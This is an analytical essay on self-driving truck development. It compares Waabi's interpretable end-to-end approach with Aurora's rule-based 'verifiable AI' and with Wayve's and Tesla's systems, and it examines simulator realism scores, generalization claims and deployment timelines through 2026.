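One well-understood cause is that a network that copies human drivers learns only from the situations those drivers got into. If a small steering error takes it half a metre towards the edge of the lane, where careful drivers rarely are, it has few examples of how to recover, and its next error is likely to be bigger. In MP3's tests, when the pure imitation network only had to propose a path, it came closer to the human's position at three seconds than any other method. When it had to drive in simulation, where each error affected what came next, it completed none of the 164 scenarios.

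The comparison supports Urtasun's claim about data efficiency, since MP3 learned from the same 5,000 recordings of 25 seconds each, about 35 hours in total. But it provides little evidence about a black box trained on millions of hours, which is what developers with large fleets would build. Those hours would include many more recoveries, and a developer can add others in simulation. Her claim that black boxes cannot reason is harder to test, because a network might compare possible futures internally without outputting any of them.

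### Aurora's rules and the "whack-a-mole" prediction

Five days before Urtasun's essay appeared, Aurora's chief executive published a competing answer, *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024). Like Urtasun, he argued that hand-written logic cannot handle real traffic. He gave the example of changing lanes into a small gap, where the right choice depends on whether the driver behind is slowing to make room.

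But Urmson thought a purely learned system would copy human faults too, such as rolling through stop signs. He expected its developers to patch each fault with more code until they were playing "whack-a-mole" with an unmaintainable system. Urtasun makes the same complaint about AV 1.0. Urmson did not name Waabi, though FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking* remarked that he "may as well have".

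Aurora encodes the firm rules of the road as "invariants", conditions that must always hold, and learns the rest from expert drivers. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) explains that one part of the system proposes paths the truck could physically drive, and another ranks them with a reward learned from human driving and applies the invariants. Apart from the invariants, this design closely resembles the Neural Motion Planner and its successors. The resemblance comes partly from earlier work by Bagnell, who helped invent "maximum margin planning" in 2006. Sadat and colleagues describe their training method as a form of it.

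The main difference is that an invariant is supposed to hold however attractive the alternative is, whereas in QuAD, speeding adds a penalty that a big enough gain in progress or comfort can outweigh. QuAD crashed, left the road, crossed a lane boundary or broke the speed limit in 8.4% of its hardest simulated tests, so its penalties did not guarantee compliance.

A truck may need to break a firm rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a crash or passing a red light because a police officer is waving it through. Each exception needs more code, and new exceptions keep appearing. Rules also depend on perception. If the system mistakes a red light for green, it can obey the rule as written and still drive into the junction.

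Waabi's published planners fit Urmson's prediction that systems sold as "end-to-end" would not be purely end-to-end, because they include penalties that people chose for traffic violations. Waymo's system fits it too, because a separate layer checks the learned system's plans. But his whack-a-mole criticism applies to black boxes, which Urtasun also rejects. In August 2026, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai gave Axios a simpler argument against relying on one end-to-end model. He said that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a vehicle on the road has no refresh button.

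Aurora has since adopted language closer to Urtasun's, if not a design closer to hers. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, from February 2026, credits "generalized AI" for the company's rapid expansion across the southern United States. By then its trucks had driven more than 250,000 miles without a driver, far too few to prove either approach safe by the RAND calculation.

### What each company means by "verifiable"

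Aurora describes its approach as "verifiable AI", and Waabi claims to have the industry's only "verifiable end-to-end AI system", but the two companies rely on different evidence. Aurora checks its system's internal predictions one by one, such as the colour of a traffic light, and adds rules that must hold. Bagnell argues that this needs exponentially less data than testing the system only as a whole. If there are 10 kinds of traffic light and 1,000 arrangements of traffic, testing them separately takes 1,010 cases, while testing every combination takes 10,000. Separate tests are enough only if the traffic doesn't affect how well the system reads the light, but it sometimes does, as when a tall lorry hides the light.

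Waabi relies on readable intermediate results and on tests of the complete system in its simulator. In her essay, Urtasun calls the goal "provably safe", by which she means strong scientific evidence gathered before deployment, not a mathematical proof. Her standard therefore depends heavily on the simulator. That makes the readable results more important, because Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough to assure systems that pose significant risks.

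### Whether a readable system is a safer one

A readable forecast explains a decision only if the decision depends on it. *V2X-WAM* (2026), a design for vehicles that share data with roadside cameras, makes this distinction explicitly, using its occupancy forecast to refine the path instead of producing it only for display. QuAD's decisions also depend on its forecast. If it brakes, engineers can list the penalties for each path and find, for example, that a 0.4 chance of a pedestrian made the penalty for keeping speed too high.

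The explanation ends there, because engineers can't interpret the features that produced the 0.4. Bagnell accepts a similar limit for Aurora, comparing it to a person who can say they thought the light was red but can't really explain why.

QuAD's tests show that a planner can be interpretable and still drive badly. Biswas and colleagues ran several planners through about 200 dangerous motorway scenarios in Waabi's simulator. They counted a run as successful if the vehicle reached its goal without a collision or traffic violation.

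| Planner | Does it plan from readable results? | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAD | Yes | 84.7% | 2.1% |
| P3 | Yes | 76.3% | 6.8% |
| OccFlow | Yes | 60.5% | 30.5% |
| Neural Motion Planner | No | 51.6% | 14.2% |
| Imitation network | No | 0.0% | 16.3% |

OccFlow, like P3, plans from an occupancy forecast, but it crashed about twice as often as the Neural Motion Planner, which didn't use its readable outputs to make decisions. The quality of the forecast mattered more than its readability. The readable planners succeeded more often, but their training also differed from that of the others, so the table can't show that readability was the cause.

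Readable predictions are most useful after something has gone wrong. Bagnell gives the example of a vehicle that fails to move at a green light. With a black box, he writes, developers can only find more data, retrain and hope. With readable predictions, they can check whether the system missed the light, misread its colour, expected another driver to run a red light, or made a bad decision. They can then collect data for the part that failed and test the correction.

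Finding one fault doesn't reveal others, though, and a fix that works on the recorded case may fail on a slightly different one. Waymo's system also produces intermediate results that engineers can read, yet its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones after the June 2026 recall.

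## Whether the system copes with roads and vehicles it has not seen

Urtasun criticizes AV 1.0 largely because it requires new engineering for each new place. To avoid that work, a system has to generalize, which means performing well in situations that were absent from its training. In June 2026, Waabi distinguished between generalizing across environments and behaviour, such as from motorways to dense city streets, and generalizing across "embodiments", meaning vehicles with different sensors, controls and physical characteristics.

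New roads and new vehicles pose different problems, and a system could handle one well and the other badly. In a new city, the scenes are unfamiliar, but the truck brakes and turns as it always has. In a new truck on a familiar road, the lidar may sit higher, so it records a different pattern of points from the same car, and the same brake command may stop the truck over a different distance.

A rare event on a familiar road, such as a mattress flying off the lorry ahead, belongs to the first kind. Such events are also the hardest to test, because a drive through a new place usually doesn't include one.

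### Why the system might generalize

When Waabi raised money in June 2024, it said its system could generalize "to any situation that might happen on the road", according to The Robot Report. In her essay that month, Urtasun gave two reasons to expect this.

The Waabi Driver turns sensor data into abstractions that people can read, and reasons with them. To avoid a mattress in the road, a network that copies human drivers needs recordings of people avoiding something similar. A planner that works from an occupancy forecast needs only a prediction that something solid will fill the lane in two seconds. It can then weigh braking against swerving as it would for a stopped car. But the network behind that prediction still learned from examples. If it mistakes the mattress for a shadow, the forecast won't show an obstacle and the planner will have no reason to brake or swerve.

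Her second reason is that the driving system practices in Waabi World, the company's closed-loop simulator. The simulator searches for scenarios likely to make the system fail, and Waabi uses simulated examples for training as well as testing.

Practice of this kind widens the training, whereas reasoning is supposed to help with situations the training left out. A truck that has trained on a thousand simulated mattresses is hardly generalizing when it avoids a real one. The difference won't matter to a freight customer, but it matters for Urtasun's claim. Nobody watching the truck swerve could tell whether practice or reasoning had helped. Her best example rules out practice. She said in April 2025 that the system had driven flawlessly in its first real rain without any training on wet conditions, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*. That is an anecdote, though,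 with no mileage or description of the rain.

### When simulated driving can replace road driving

In *Simulator realism* (2025), Urtasun described three increasingly demanding uses for a simulator: catching software bugs, predicting where the driving system will fail, and supplying evidence for a safety case. Only the third would let a developer replace most of the road miles that the RAND calculation requires.

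The truck has to drive in simulation as it would on the road. If simulated lidar returns are cleaner than real ones, the virtual truck could detect a pedestrian a second earlier and stop in time when the real truck might not. Delays in the onboard computer also matter, since a truck moving at 30 metres a second travels three metres in a tenth of a second. Waabi therefore simulates the computer's delays and the truck's gear shifts as well as the scene, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*.

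Urtasun announced in March 2025 that Waabi World had achieved a realism score of 99.7%. To measure it, Waabi records a real truck's drive and builds a "digital twin" of the scene, a virtual copy that includes the other road users, the weather and the road surface. The copy sets the starting conditions. The same release of the driving software then drives a virtual truck for some tens of seconds, while the simulated traffic reacts to it. Waabi compares the path of the virtual truck with that of the real one:

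$$\text{realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

In the syndicated article that TTNews carried, Urtasun said that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator can predict "where everything will be within 10 centimeters". That is an error of 0.33%, which gives the 99.7% figure. Waabi ran many thousands of these comparisons. Each lasted about 20 seconds, because no simulator can follow a complex real scene for much longer.

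Comparing matched drives is a better test than the usual comparison of overall statistics. Urtasun points out that a truck could brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality but for different reasons, such as phantom pedestrians in the simulator and scraps of tyre on the real road. The statistics would match even though the simulator had predicted none of the real failures.

An average of 99.7% still allows for some large errors. If 999 comparisons had an error of 0.2% and one had an error of 100%, the average error would be 0.3% and the score would still be 99.7%. Over 20 seconds at 30 metres a second, 0.3% of the distance is 1.8 metres. An error of that size along the lane is usually harmless, but a sideways one would take a truck 2.6 metres wide out of a 3.7-metre lane, where it has only about half a metre to spare on each side. Urtasun's article gives neither the worst results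 nor separate figures for sideways error.

A deeper limitation is that Waabi can check its simulator only against real drives. It can do this for merges and lane changes, which its trucks make every day, but hardly at all for near-collisions. Those are the events it needs the simulator for, because they are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage. The five examples Urtasun published, which scored from 99.0% to 99.8%, consist of lane changes, merges and a motorway exit. A recording also cannot show how other drivers would have responded if new software had made the truck do something else.

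Urtasun called the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, said in the TTNews article that a 99.7% match was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details. Shotton's assessment is better. The score is good evidence that the simulator reproduces routine motorway driving, but weak evidence that it reproduces emergencies.

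Two academics are more sceptical of simulated evidence in general. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that using simulated data both to build and to validate these virtual worlds would "most certainly lead to deaths". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the "ground truth" was when one AI system tests another. In Waabi's method, the ground truth for everyday driving is the recorded drive. Urtasun told Axios that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it, and FreightWaves reported that Waabi was offering regulators access to its simulator.

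### Three demonstrations

Waabi has announced three advances in generalization since the start of 2025, and the company or its chief executive is the source for each result.

| Demonstration | New element | Distance | Person aboard | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface streets, early 2025 | Type of road | Not given | Yes | Not given |
| Peterbilt to Volvo, June 2026 | Truck | Not given | Not stated, but likely | Not given |
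| Dallas to San Antonio, September 2026 | Route | About 300 miles | Yes, a safety driver | One |

Freight journeys begin and end on local roads, or surface streets. Urtasun and Ron (2025), in *Waabi unlocks direct-to-customer model with surface street driving capabilities*, wrote that the system became "feature complete" on motorways and surface streets in the first quarter of 2025. They meant that Waabi had implemented every feature it would need to remove the driver. The term does not measure how often the system fails. Waabi had been working on surface streets since 2024, so the result shows that one system can cover both types of road, but not that it did so without engineering for surface streets.

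Waabi makes a stronger claim about the Volvo VNL Autonomous. It had trained its system to drive a Peterbilt 579, and said the system then drove the Volvo "zero-shot", with no fine-tuning and no new data from the road or the simulator. Waabi also said the Volvo drove on motorways and complex city streets without human intervention from the first mile. Nils Jaeger, Volvo's head of autonomous trucks, called the road testing an important proof point, but he is not neutral, because Volvo has invested $200 million in Waabi, according to Trucking Dive.

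A design like Waabi's published planners could make such a transfer easier. If the perception network converts each truck's sensor readings into the same kind of occupancy forecast, the planner can keep its learned costs and change only the figures for the truck's length, turning and braking. The hard part would be perception from sensors in new positions. Waabi had some control over this because the Volvo carried Waabi's own sensors and computers, according to BusinessGhana's *Waabi unveils autonomous truck made in partnership with Volvo*, a reprint of an October 2025 TechCrunch report. Both vehicles are also heavy tractor units for motorway freight. Moving from one to the other is useful to a truck maker, but it is a much smaller step than the move to humanoid robots that Urtasun has predicted.

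"Zero-shot" also describes only the learned software. People still have to mount and calibrate the sensors and connect the computer to the brakes. Waabi and Volvo announced in October 2025 that they had integrated the system into the truck, eight months before they announced the transfer.

The motorway run, which Forbes reported on 22 September 2026, is the only one of the three with a published route. Forbes Italia's *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute* (2026) reports that a test truck drove from Dallas to San Antonio in one morning, taking about four and a half hours at an average of about 60 miles an hour. Those figures give a distance of about 270 miles, so the figure of 300 is rounded up. Waabi had not practised the route in simulation or on the road. Urtasun told Forbes that the safety driver never had to take over. MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker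 Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026) quotes her as saying that the truck did this with "no data, no engineering, no retraining".

The route was new, but Waabi's trucks had been driving in Texas since 2023, regularly between Dallas and Houston, so the system had plenty of experience of Texan motorways, road signs and drivers. It is unclear from Urtasun's published remarks whether the truck had a detailed map of the road, and the article doesn't describe the weather or traffic.

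### What one clean run can show

If a truck needs a human to intervene once every $m$ miles on average, and the need arises at random, the chance of a clean 300-mile run is

$$P = e^{-300/m}$$

A truck that needed help every 100 miles on average would have a 5% chance of completing the run without an intervention. The chance rises to 74% at one intervention every 1,000 miles and 97% at one every 10,000. The run is therefore good evidence that the truck doesn't need help every 50 miles, but weak evidence of whether the system is mediocre or excellent.

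A single run of this length provides almost no information about serious crashes. Urtasun puts life-threatening accidents at about one per 10 million miles of human driving, so the RAND method would require 100,000 such runs, all of them clean.

How much a single announced success shows also depends on the number of attempts. A truck that succeeded only 5% of the time would have about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 tries. Nothing suggests that Waabi picked its best attempt, but one announced success can't rule that out.

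Varied driving tests generalization better than long distances do. A morning on one motorway includes few kinds of roadworks and probably one kind of weather. A more informative test would have an outsider choose 50 routes in advance that are unfamiliar to the system, some in other states or in snow, and compare the intervention rate there with the rate on roads the system already knows. If the two rates were close, Waabi would have shown that its system generalizes as it claims.

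The September run showed that the system could complete an unfamiliar motorway route without preparation. The lack of practice was more remarkable than the clean run itself, because Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, also said that month that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston route without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Yet in December, Waabi said of a new cement route that it had greatly shortened the time it needs to open one, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *AI卡车为AI数据中心运水泥 开启智能自建循环* (2026). Opening a route evidently still takes time, although some of that time presumably goes on loading sites and customers' schedules.

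### Wayve, Tesla and the claim about black boxes

Urtasun argues that black-box systems cannot reason and so generalize poorly. The best counterexample is Wayve, which trains its system end to end and says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities around the world without first mapping them or writing code for local quirks. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that Wayve designed the system to work with many kinds of sensors and chips, so the company is also trying to make it generalize across vehicles.

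Wayve's evidence has the same weaknesses as Waabi's. The company reported it, and the article doesn't say how often drivers intervened. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, was in the driver's seat when the system drove him around the San Francisco Bay Area. But if one supervised run between two Texan cities counts in favour of Urtasun's approach, supervised driving in hundreds of cities has to count in favour of Wayve's. By that standard, the claim that black boxes can't cope with new places looks wrong.

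Wayve's system might not be a pure black box, however, because it also produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Nissan plans to put the system in a people carrier in Japan by March 2028. Even so, its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, who called the system the "most advanced", said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. This supports Urtasun's separate objection that such systems are hard to verify.

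Tesla, which also uses an end-to-end model, is a weaker counterexample. It is expanding its robotaxi service in Austin and other cities and says its AI needs neither high-definition maps nor long training for new routes. But Forbes Italia reports that Tesla appears to rely heavily on remote human operators to prevent problems. If so, the expansion doesn't show how well the software generalizes on its own.

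Neither company's results settle whether a black box can handle rare emergencies or whether it needs far more data than Waabi's system to reach the same standard. Comparing their data needs would require each company's failure rate on unfamiliar roads and the amount of data it used. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy than traditional ones, but declined to call either safer.

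### Forecasts and trucks on the road

In June 2024, Urtasun wrote that new funding would let Waabi launch fully driverless trucks by 2025. After Waabi's partnership with Volvo began in early 2025, the plan was to hold a driverless demonstration on public roads at the end of that year and launch commercially soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *Waabi and Volvo team up to build self driving trucks at scale*. In August, Waabi (2025) still expected to launch driverless trucks "later this year".

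By the end of October the target had changed. Urtasun told BetaKit that Waabi was on track for "driverless software readiness" by the end of the year and would keep an observer in the cab until a truck with fully redundant hardware was ready (*Waabi's self-driving system now powers Volvo's new autonomous truck*). Waabi ran trucks with nobody aboard that month, but on a closed course in Phoenix. For those runs it had to add backup power, computing, steering and braking, and software to detect faults that an onboard operator would otherwise notice (Waabi, *From closed course to public roads*, 2025).

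Waabi missed its 2025 target. Its explanation is plausible, since a truck that loses its steering at motorway speed needs a second steering system however well its AI generalizes. But it also means a flexible AI driver was never enough for a launch, although Urtasun had said in 2024 that Waabi had "everything we need". Outsiders can't check "software readiness" as directly as they can see whether a cab is empty.

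In September 2026, Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the system was ready "today" and was waiting only for Volvo to finish validating its truck, which he expected by the end of the year. BetaKit's Alex Riehl reported that Ron forecast deployment in Texas by early 2027 and across the southern states by the end of 2027. Trucking Dive reported that Volvo plans to start fully driverless motorway operations in the first quarter of 2027 and to have more than 300 autonomous trucks by the end of that year.

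Volvo (2026) announced on 5 October that it and Waabi had begun hauling freight for their first joint customer, the logistics company Warp. The trucks run between Dallas and Houston with an observer in the driver's seat, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). The December cement deliveries are probably supervised too, since CFi.CN reports that Waabi plans to go driverless next year. BetaKit's Jesse Cole described those deliveries as ahead of Ron's forecast, but that seems to compare supervised work with a forecast of driverless work.

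Aurora, which combines learned driving with fixed rules, is further along. It launched a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in 2025, though by that October the trucks had a human observer aboard. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks in July, and its manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

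Aurora's business is still small. According to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), it had revenue of $2 million and a net loss of $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, and it plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Forbes Italia describes Aurora's expansion as slower than Waabi hopes its own will be, because Aurora concentrates on familiar routes. So far, though, Aurora's method has put more autonomous freight on the road than Waabi's. Urtasun predicts that Aurora's costs will mount as it adds routes while Waabi's will not, but neither company yet serves enough places to test this.
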